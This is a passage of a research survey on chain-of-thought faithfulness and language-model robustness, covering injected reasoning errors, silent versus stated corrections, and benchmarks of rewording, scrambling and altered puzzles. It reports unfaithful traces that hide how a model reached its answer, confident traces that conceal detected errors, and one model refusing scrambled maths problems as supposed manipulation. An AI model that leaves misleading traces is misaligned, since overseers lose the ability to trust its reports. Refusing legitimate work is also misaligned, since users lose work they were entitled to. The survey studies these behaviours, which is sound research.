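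So neither strict dependence nor robustness is a sensible policy for every step. This also makes experiments with injected errors harder to interpret. The written step in these experiments is always wrong, so r, the probability that it is correct, is 0, and the model should always use the recomputed value. In ordinary use r might be 0.99. If a model's recomputations are less reliable than that, and it weighs evidence correctly for ordinary use, it will follow injected errors and do badly on a robustness benchmark.

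The assumptions are also generous. If a model wrote the step itself, it may misread the question the same way twice, in which case the two figures agree and there is no conflict to weigh. Wrong values also aren't spread evenly. A failed attempt at 4 × 3 is more likely to give 7, from adding instead of multiplying, than 31. If failed recomputations give a particular value ten times as often as an even spread implies, and the model gets that value, the odds that the written step is correct rise tenfold.

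A more basic gap is that the calculation only concerns the answer. A model could weigh the evidence perfectly, answer 8, and leave "4 × 3 = 14" uncorrected in the trace. The answer would be right, but an overseer who relied on the trace would have the wrong idea of how the model reached that answer.

### What models learn from noisy chains

In real training data nobody knows r or s. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built an artificial task in which they could set both. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on chains such as

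> 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the problem, the second is the written step, and the last number is the solution. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock and −1 becomes 96. Each standard training set held two million chains. With probability ε₁, the researchers replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in the problem with a random one, and with probability ε₂ they did the same to the product in the written step. The solution always came from the uncorrupted problem, so when the problem and step disagreed, the model had to guess which to rely on.

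Wang and colleagues define faithfulness in two ways. Under the consistency-based definition, a model is faithful if it writes the correct step and the correct solution for every problem. They point out that a model could meet this definition by working out the solution first and filling in the step afterwards. Their intervention-based definition therefore depends on what the model does when someone changes the step. If e₁ is the problem and e₂ is the step, a model that reasons perfectly stepwise always gives the value of e₂ as its solution, whatever e₁ is, while a perfect skip-step reasoner always gives the value of e₁, whatever e₂ is. A perfectly faithful model reasons stepwise and also writes the correct step for every problem. Any model that is faithful in this sense is also faithful in the consistency-based sense, but not the other way around.

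The two conflicting demands correspond to stepwise reasoning, which depends strictly on the written step, and skip-step reasoning, which is robust to any change in it.

To find out which one a model had learned, the researchers replaced the product in its step with a random number and counted how often its preferred solution stayed the same. For each level of noise in the problems, they found a threshold for noise in the steps. Below the threshold, almost every solution changed, so the models were following the step. Above it, the share of unchanged solutions rose sharply as models began to skip the step.

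The odds formula, with r = 1 − ε₂ and s = 1 − ε₁, predicts roughly where each model will end up. The trained models make few arithmetic mistakes, so s reflects the reliability of the problem as printed.

| Noise in problem (ε₁) | Noise in step (ε₂) | Odds from the formula | Behaviour late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | About 11 to 1 for the step | Follows the step |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Even | Close to a random guess when the two disagree |
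| 0.01 | 0.1 | About 11 to 1 for the problem | Skips the step |

The match is good but not perfect. With equal noise, the best policy is to split the probability between the two candidate solutions. The model instead spread it over nearly all 97 numbers and had not learned the better policy when training stopped after 62,500 updates.

At low noise, the thresholds also depart from the formula. If only evidence mattered, models would stop following the step as soon as steps became noisier than problems, at ε₂ = ε₁, but they kept following it beyond that point. Even with no noise, when following and skipping the step fit the training data equally well, they learned to follow it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, because evaluating the step takes one operation and evaluating the problem takes two. Their explanation is supported by a test with harder problems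 of the form (a + b) × c − d, where models tolerated noisier steps before they began to skip them. Reversing the order of problem and step did not change which expression the model relied on.

The model's behaviour also changed during training. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, it first learned to follow the step, which gave it about 90% accuracy. It then became uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed. This is a crude form of checking, since the model must compare the two expressions to do it. Finally, it learned to skip the step, which raised accuracy to about 99%. Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training on written reasoning may therefore make traces less faithful.

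By their definition, the model was already unfaithful in the middle stage, while its accuracy stayed at about 90%. Accuracy rose to 99% only when the model skipped the step, so remaining perfectly faithful would have meant accuracy nine percentage points lower. The experiment can't determine whether that loss is worth accepting for a trace that an overseer can rely on, or is a reason not to define faithfulness as obedience to the written step.

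One of the further experiments gives weaker support to the researchers' conclusion that shortcuts reduce faithfulness. They report that on problems of the form (a − b) × c, models relied less on the step when c was 0, 2 or half the modulus. But when c is 0, the solution is 0 whatever the step contains, so even a perfect stepwise reasoner would not change its solution.

It is also uncertain how far these results carry over to large models. The main networks had three layers and learned only by predicting the next symbol. Wang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which shapes the traces of current reasoning models. The timing of the stages, and sometimes the final stage itself, also varied with the random seed.

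### Allowing corrections that the model states

Another response is to accept either 6 or 8, as long as the trace accounts for it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls a stated correction a faithful recovery and a silent correction an unfaithful one. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a score. After inserting a misleading step, they count the model as faithful in two cases:

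- it explicitly corrects the step and reaches its original answer;
- it doesn't correct the step and reaches the answer that the step implies.

This removes the contradiction, because a model can meet the condition on every trace. Six open reasoning models met it in 46–58% of cases on a set of difficult science questions.

Four conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful trace help explain why a model should state its corrections. Each step must matter to the answer (relevance), the answer must depend on the reasoning (dependence), the trace must include all the critical causes of the answer (completeness), and the reasoning should be valid (soundness). They imagine a trace in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. In their view, this silent correction violates relevance, completeness and soundness, but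 not necessarily dependence, since even a wrong step can support later ones. Stating the correction would restore completeness, because a reader would learn why 16 became 13.

Stating the correction would not restore relevance, at least not by the paper's informal test, under which a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Every step that a model reliably corrects is irrelevant by this test, whether or not the model mentions the correction. Anyone who wants to accept stated corrections has to relax the test.

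*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which gives the most formal version of the idea, has a similar problem. It sets two requirements based on which answer each part of an output supports. First, the output must be consistent, so each part must support the same answer as the text before it or name a specific reason for departing from it. Second, the injected reasoning must have causal influence, so either the model's new reasoning or its final answer must support something different from what it supported without the injection.

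Suppose a model meets "4 × 3 = 14", writes that the product is 12, and concludes 8. It has been consistent, but its reasoning and its answer both support 8, as they did before the error, so by the formula the injected text had no causal influence and the output is unfaithful. A model that follows the error and answers 6 passes the test. Read literally, the definition therefore reintroduces strict dependence. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Han and colleagues trace most failures to inconsistency, so corrections that are stated and carried through to the answer may account for only a few of them. Outputs were least often faithful on code (24%) and maths (28%), compared with 70% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that models have to repair local errors to finish code and maths tasks at all, which makes silent corrections more likely.

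Even without this flaw, the rule leaves developers to decide when a model should correct an error. A model can get a perfect score from Xiong and colleagues by following every error or by correcting every error. They say that they care more about consistent behaviour than about factual correctness, which makes sense for a measure of faithfulness. A stated correction may also be a rationalization after the fact, so words like "wait, that should be 12" don't show that the correction led to the answer.

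Whether a correction is stated or silent is hard to measure reliably. Jia and Mu had a language model judge which of their continuations were silent corrections. When they reworded the judge's instructions, the share of recoveries it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators working from fixed definitions agreed with each other on 97.4% of cases, so people can draw the distinction consistently. But their consensus matched the original automatic labels only 76% of the time, mostly because the judge had labelled corrections as stated when the annotators considered them silent. The match was 96% for the simpler question of whether the error had propagated, so a rule that depends on whether a correction is stated relies on the less reliable of the two measurements.

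The rule also can't apply to anything a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 65% of wrong traces expressed high confidence even though a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, marked them as likely errors. A reader of those traces would have had no warning, though the probe's result may not mean that the model noticed a mistake.

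It is unclear how often models silently correct errors that no experimenter inserted. Barez and colleagues cite Arcuschin and colleagues as having documented this in natural traces, but Arcuschin and colleagues found no evidence of it except in cases where the test questions had probably been in the training data. If silent correction is rare in natural traces, the conflict over it may matter most when a wrong step comes from outside the model.

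### Separating steps that a model can check from steps that it cannot

Suppose Ana's question doesn't give the price, so the model looks it up. Its trace contains the line "The shop lists pens at $3". If an experimenter changes the 3 to a 4, the bill becomes $16 and her change $4. Nothing in the question contradicts this, and a model that still answered $8 would be guessing or recalling the price from somewhere else.

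When the model has to look up a price, dependence and robustness no longer conflict. The question has no right answer without the price, so the target function has to take the looked-up price as an input. If the price changes, the model's answer should change too, just as it should when the $20 note is replaced with a $50 note. The line "4 × 3 = 14" is different because it can be checked using only the question and the rules of arithmetic.

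This distinction is an extreme case of weighing evidence. If a model has no information about a price that could be any of 100 values, its own guess is right with probability s = 0.01. Even if lookups are right only half the time, the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the written price.

Models already seem to behave a little like this. Jia and Mu found that error propagation rises as tasks get harder for the model, for example from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, which depends heavily on recall. We would expect this if models overrule a step mainly when they can produce a better one, but it doesn't prove that they weigh anything.

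The distinction can conflict with the rule about stated corrections. Xiong and colleagues insert misleading steps that misquote the question's answer options, for instance by swapping their letters. They score a model as faithful if it follows the misquotation and answers with the shifted letter. But the question states the options correctly, and the model could have checked them there, so by the standard used here it should not have followed the misquotation.

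How well a model can check a claim also varies by degree and depends on the model. A large model can immediately verify a three-digit product that a small one can't, so accepting the same wrong product could be reasonable for the small model and a failure for the large one. Models can usually check looked-up facts to some extent too. If the website listed pens at $3,000, a good model would suspect a mistake. And if models must accept what they can't check, anyone who controls the website can determine their answers.

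A developer could combine the three ideas by having the model correct a step if its own check is more reliable than the step, follow the step otherwise, and report every correction. This rule is consistent because it prescribes one response to each altered trace. To grade a model by it, however, an experimenter would need to estimate s for each step and each model, for instance by posing the step as a separate question many times. The experimenter would also need an estimate of r that reflects ordinary use, where most written steps are right.

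## Experiments that change wording, order and irrelevant facts

Rewording a model's question does not create the conflicting demands that rewriting its reasoning can. The difficulties with invariance tests are practical. Experimenters have to make sure that an edit should not affect the answer, and then find out whether a changed answer came from the edit or from random sampling.

### Wording

One way to reword a question safely is to fill in a template. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each one 50 times. Software confirmed that the original values still gave the original answer. The researchers also read ten samples per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. Changing the names affected the 25 models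 less than changing the numbers did. However, new numbers usually change the right answer, so they test more than invariance. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical set of variants, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the spread in accuracy across sets of variants as a sign of fragility. For Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, the best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. But if a model solves 80% of variants and its failures fall at random, the best and worst of 50 sets of 100 problems will differ by about 18 points. A 12-point gap therefore adds little to what the model's accuracy already shows. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) uses Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper as a case study in why language model evaluations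 need basic statistics.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied a wider range of edits to eight existing benchmarks. They added typos and extra spaces, split and merged words, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. A language model judged 100 samples of each combination of benchmark and edit, and three experts labelled 35 samples of each for the riskiest edits, such as typos and merged words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information.

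The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst edit in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Padding | Added personas and phrases | Paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
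| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The paper's headline drop of up to about 21% comes from one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on padded questions. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model in the table except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

Golsefid found similarly small effects in a test that gave more weight to heavier rewordings. o4-mini's score fell from 98.0% on the original school problems to 96.5% on the paraphrased ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 94.3% to 91.7%.

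### Order

Logic puzzles are convenient for testing the effect of order because shuffling the rules cannot change what follows from them. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) generated puzzles from rules such as "If A then B" and counted a response as correct only if its whole proof was valid. On puzzles that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo solved 96.5% when the rules appeared in the order the proof used them, and 76–84.5% when they appeared in other orders.

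They also reordered the sentences in 220 school maths problems by hand and checked that the answers stayed the same. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. In one problem, Thomas withdraws money, loses 10 banknotes on the way home, and later changes what he has left into smaller notes. The reordered version mentions the loss last. The words "while getting home" still show when it happened, but all four models in the study got the answer wrong. The paper prints one model's working, which subtracts the 10 notes at the end.

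These results overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering. For each maths problem, the researchers had a program try different orders until one made a model fail, and they used that order if the correct answer stayed the same. The 9-point drop therefore measures the effect of orders selected to cause failure.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled text much more thoroughly. They applied 13 perturbations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Some perturbations reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word. Others write the problem in a zigzag across a grid, mix it with a second problem, or redefine words, so that "Forbid" means "Let". The researchers wrote a program to reverse each perturbation, which guarantees that no information was lost.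 The prompt explained how to undo every perturbation except one, which only inserted "not not" before words.

The researchers sampled eight answers per problem from each proprietary model and 16 from each open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. The largest average loss among open-weight models was about 54%, with Nemotron-7B losing 53% and Qwen3-30B 47%. All the models stayed fairly accurate when words were redefined, but perturbations that broke words into separate letters reduced some open-weight models' accuracy to zero.

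Even the direction of the writing mattered. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the zigzag ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. Qwen3-30B scored 16% with the horizontal zigzag and about 1% with the vertical one.

Decoding a scrambled problem is extra work, and a model may fail at it even if it could solve the underlying problem. Golikov and colleagues' description of the perturbations as leaving the difficulty unchanged is therefore true only of the mathematics. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on problems laid out around the edge of a rectangle, and solved none of them. The limit was 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted any answer that reached it as wrong.

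One experiment removed decoding from the test by putting several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. The open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, still did worse on the last problem when others came before it. By then, the context contained the model's own work on unrelated problems, which suggests that a model's reasoning can distract it.

### Irrelevant facts

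In an early test of distraction, Shi, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, 2023) created altered versions of 100 school math problems by adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the shoe size of a character's father. They generated the sentences from templates and checked by hand that none affected the answer. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones, but it solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%.

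Mirzadeh and colleagues made the distraction harder to spot by adding clauses that looked relevant but, in their judgement, did not affect the calculation. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, which they took as evidence that models imitate reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

Some of those clauses may have been relevant. Suppose Ana's problem added that one of her four pens doesn't write. Someone used to school maths would probably ignore this, but someone else might wonder whether she had to pay for it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest on frontier models of 2026, found that the effect shrank drastically after questions were removed if the added clause could affect the calculation. The paper attributes this to the models reasonably acting on information that might have been important. If so, much of the original drop came from disagreement about the target function.

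Ambiguity can't explain every case of distraction. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems from graphs of the reasoning steps, much like the causal model of Ana's purchase. They used the graphs to control exactly where they added distractors. Irrelevant context still led models to choose the wrong steps and make more arithmetic mistakes.

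Stronger models seem to resist this kind of distraction better. Golsefid's tests added sentences to problems and used an automatic judge to confirm that they were irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 89% to 68%, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within about two points of their original scores.

### Stable averages that hide changed answers

Most of these results are differences in average accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers. If an edit makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average doesn't change.

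Romanou and colleagues looked beyond averages by splitting the variation in correctness into two parts:

> total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second when a model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The second part made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But the researchers acknowledge that, because they ran each version only once, this part also includes changes that would have happened without any edit.

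Such changes can be common. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will differ in correctness 18% of the time, because

> 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

An experimenter who asks once before an edit and once after it would wrongly attribute these flips to the edit.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) separated the two kinds of flip by sampling repeatedly. The researchers took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of them. The words were strings of random letters, which can hardly bear on the answer, so this avoids arguments about relevance. Each question was asked 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, using each of ten different texts twice.

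Let Δᵢ be the share of right answers to question i with the added text, minus the share without it. Zhang and colleagues then calculated

- instability, the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions, so that gains and losses cannot cancel out;
- worst-tail degradation, the average loss on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most.

Both measures are usually above zero even if the added text has no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, the share of correct answers in two batches of 20 differs by about 13 percentage points on average through chance alone. To correct for this, the researchers drew simulated "before" and "after" batches from the answers without added text, calculated both measures on these, and subtracted the results from the original scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, chance accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's original score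 on each measure, with 2.2 of the 4.6 points of instability and 10.6 of the 20.6 points of worst-tail degradation.

The next table gives results for MMLU-Pro after this correction. Reasoning was off, except for Gemini, which used its lowest setting.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
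| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's average accuracy barely changed, but it fell by almost 16 points on the questions where it dropped most. The corrected figures may be too low, because noise inflates an average of absolute values less when there is a real effect. In a second method, the researchers used half of the answers to identify the questions with the largest losses and the other half to measure those losses. This gave somewhat larger losses, of 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4.

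The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of zero with the changes in another. Within a single model, the changes in one half of its answers had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other half, so the changes are repeatable. Models changed more on questions where they were already unsure, but their uncertainty didn't predict whether the added text would help or hurt. Random web pages, earlier unrelated questions and as few as ten tokens of made-up words also flipped answers.

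Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but did not remove it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 improved sharply when its reasoning setting was raised from none to low, but raising it from medium to high did not further reduce its worst-tail degradation.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about frontier models

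Golikov and colleagues describe frontier models as largely resilient, apart from Claude's refusals, while Romanou and colleagues say they are about as sensitive as open-weight models. The two papers' measurements of frontier models differ less than their conclusions do. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3% and 8% on average on the scrambled AIME problems, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost 2.6 and 5.1 points in Brittlebench. The results for open-weight models differ much more, with average losses of up to 54% on the AIME problems and between 3.6 and 11.5 points in Brittlebench.

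The choice of perturbation probably explains much of this difference. A weaker model can still read a question with a few typos, so it loses only a little accuracy, but it can't solve a problem written in a zigzag if it can't decode the text. Scrambling therefore separates strong models from weak ones much more than typos do, and makes the strong ones look robust by comparison.

The measures also differ. Golikov and colleagues average over all 13 perturbations, whereas Romanou and colleagues take the worst edit in each of four groups and average the four results. On the same data, taking the worst edit in each group would always give a loss at least as large as averaging the edits within each group.

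The models also had different amounts of room to reason. GPT-5.4 attempted the AIME problems at its highest reasoning setting, while Brittlebench required only the letter of an answer and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5 would have been steadier with more reasoning. But when Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss under three word-level edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. No model appears in both benchmarks, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Running the same models at the same reasoning settings on both sets of perturbations would help.

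The current best estimate is that harmless edits lower frontier models' accuracy by a few points on average, with much larger effects on some questions. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these experiments, was the most consistently stable of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested without reasoning.

### Whether robustness comes with being good at the task

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that if models become robust simply by getting better at a task, researchers may not need to work on robustness separately. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with 24 versions of every question. The versions combined different paraphrases, numbers of worked examples, kinds of random noise, and temperatures, which control how random a model's choices are. They counted a model as robust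 on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On a dataset of film reviews, for example, the models were 95–97% accurate, and they were robust on 81–94% of questions. They were much less robust on harder datasets.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a model that is always right always gives the same answer. To account for that, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how often all 24 answers would agree if each were independently right with a probability equal to the model's accuracy. At 97% accuracy, they would agree about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). The models' answers agreed far more often than that.

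But this baseline assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose that 97 out of 100 reviews are so easy for a model that it always gets them right, and the other three are so confusing that it always gets them wrong. Its accuracy is 97%, and its answers are consistent on at least 97% of the reviews, well above the baseline of 48%. Beating the baseline may therefore show only that a model's mistakes are concentrated on certain questions. The models also ran at temperatures above zero, so the test mixes the effects of the edits with ordinary randomness.

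Models that are about equally accurate can differ in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were only one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were also only one point apart on MMLU-Pro, yet GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation was more than twice GPT-5.5's. Accuracy seems to be a good guide to which tasks a model will handle consistently, but not to which of two similar models is more consistent.

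Less accurate models are sometimes more robust. GPT-4o-mini solved 89% of Golsefid's original problems and phi4-mini 72%, but when Golsefid added unnecessary material to the problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 65% and phi4-mini 78%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support this point with a benchmark of questions about tables, but the benchmark's robustness score can mislead because it measures how little a model's results vary. On the benchmark's financial questions, Llama 3.1-8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness score (63%).

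Training can also change a model's robustness without changing its skill much. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with the version from before its final stages of training. Those stages raised its accuracy on MMLU, a predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 72.5% to 73.8%, but also raised its instability from 3.7 to 6.3 points. In OLMo-3, whose developers release copies from throughout training, the stage that teaches the model to imitate example responses changed accuracy only modestly but increased instability substantially.

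## Experiments that change or corrupt the premises

The edits in the previous section should not change a model's answer. Other experiments change a condition that the answer depends on, as contrast sets do, so a model fails if it gives the same answer. Some make the conditions contradictory or impossible, so that no ordinary answer is right.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of a problem about a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water. In the original, the boat sails downstream from A to B in 8 hours with a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long the return takes. The boat makes 18 km/h downstream, so the distance is 144 km, and the return at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the changed version, the boat drifts for the 8 hours, so it covers only 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's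 o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, still answered 12 hours.

The RoR-Bench benchmark contains 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese and 57 pairs about images. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly from online brain teasers and puzzle sets for children, and altered each one. The altered version had to require a completely different method, have only one reasonable answer, and look as much like the original as possible. Annotators could not just change the numbers, as with Ana's $50 note, because models handle such changes well.

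On the text problems, o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% and 23%. The average drop across all models was 52 points. Each model had five attempts at each problem, and o1 got at least one right on only 43% of the altered problems, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the drop. The results don't show how often models miss changes in everyday questions, because the annotators chose puzzles with well-known solutions and altered them so that the old solution would be tempting.

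Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar weakness when they tested eleven models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 handwritten variants of them. The leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but the best on the variants, OpenAI's o3, solved only 60%, and GPT-4o solved 30%. In one variant, a man who needs exactly 4 litres of water already has a jug containing 4 litres. The right number of pours is zero, but a model answered one.

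These models may have overlooked the change. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked for a different failure called reasoning rigidity, in which a model understands the changed condition and then overrides it. One of their examples alters Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which a breeding pair and its descendants multiply month by month. In their version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

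To distinguish overriding the changed condition from misunderstanding it, the researchers had a language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the condition. They calculated accuracy only on the responses that did. On 80 altered puzzles, 96% of responses from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reflected the condition with thinking mode on, but only 38% of those reached the right answer. With thinking mode off, 84% reflected the condition, and 74% of those reached the right answer.

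Thinking also lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score on these puzzles from 73% to 53%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% with or without it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that "thinking" models did better than "non-thinking" ones from the same company, but they compared different models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the better scores may come from general progress. Jang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they switched thinking on and off within the same model. Their results suggest that thinking can cause rigidity but doesn't always do so.

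Less thinking is not a good remedy. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's thinking early raised its score on altered competition problems from 30% to 51% but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

The 84 altered maths problems in this study are weaker evidence than the puzzles because some contain errors. A small language model proposed the changes, a stronger one filtered them, and a person reviewed what remained, but a model that reasoned carefully could still lose marks on two of the sample problems. One asks for every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and its official answer is 3 or −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. The other asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

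### People and newer models

Brain teasers trick people too, so models might not be alone in scoring low on altered puzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same riddles. In one real riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which requires no trick. The researchers altered 30 riddles in this way and posed both versions ten times to each of nine models. They also gave 100 people three real riddles and three altered ones each.

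| | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

When models got an altered riddle wrong, 91% of the time they had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

The comparison favours people in one respect. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so those who remained had no memorized solution to mislead them, while the models often did. Given the first 40% of each real riddle and asked for the rest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the real version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. But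 memorization doesn't make failure inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved far more of the altered versions.

In 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still failed by giving the familiar solution to a changed problem, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had largely overcome this on these riddles. It is uncertain whether thinking models are still rigid too, because all nine models answered without extended thinking. The prompt also asked for a definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to work anything out.

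### Could the odd condition be a typing error?

A model that ignores an odd condition may be doing what a helpful reader would do. In another RoR-Bench problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the original they drive towards each other. In the altered version, which differs by a single character in Chinese, they drive apart, so the literal answer is "never". But a teacher who saw the altered version on a worksheet might well assume a misprint and work out 300 ÷ (60 + 70), or about 2.3 hours.

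How reasonable that is depends on how often people mean each version and how often they mistype. Among people who have one of the two versions in mind, let p be the share who mean the altered one. Let e be the probability that someone who means the familiar version types the altered one by mistake. If people who mean the altered version always type it correctly, the odds in favour of the literal reading are

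> odds = p / ((1 − p)e)

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 means the altered question, and that one in 10,000 of the others types it by mistake. The odds are then about 10 to 1 that the question is meant literally. An unusual question can deserve a literal answer when the particular slip that would produce it is even rarer. If only one person in 100,000 means the altered question, the odds are about 10 to 1 that it is a typing error.

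Some test problems are worded so that they seem to contain a mistake. One puzzle in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' set has three ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and asks for the probability that two of them collide head-on. The expected answer is 0, since all the ants go the same way. But a random choice needs more than one option, so it is understandable that a model changed the phrase to "randomly pick a direction" and gave the familiar answer, 3/4.

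Yan and colleagues tested the objection by placing a control prompt before each problem. The prompt guaranteed that the problem was correct and told the model to follow its literal meaning strictly. If the models had only been correcting what looked like a mistake in the problem, this should have restored most of the lost accuracy. Instead, the average score on altered problems rose by 5 points, closing about a tenth of the 52-point gap. The score rose from 30% to 41% for o1 and from 23% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1.

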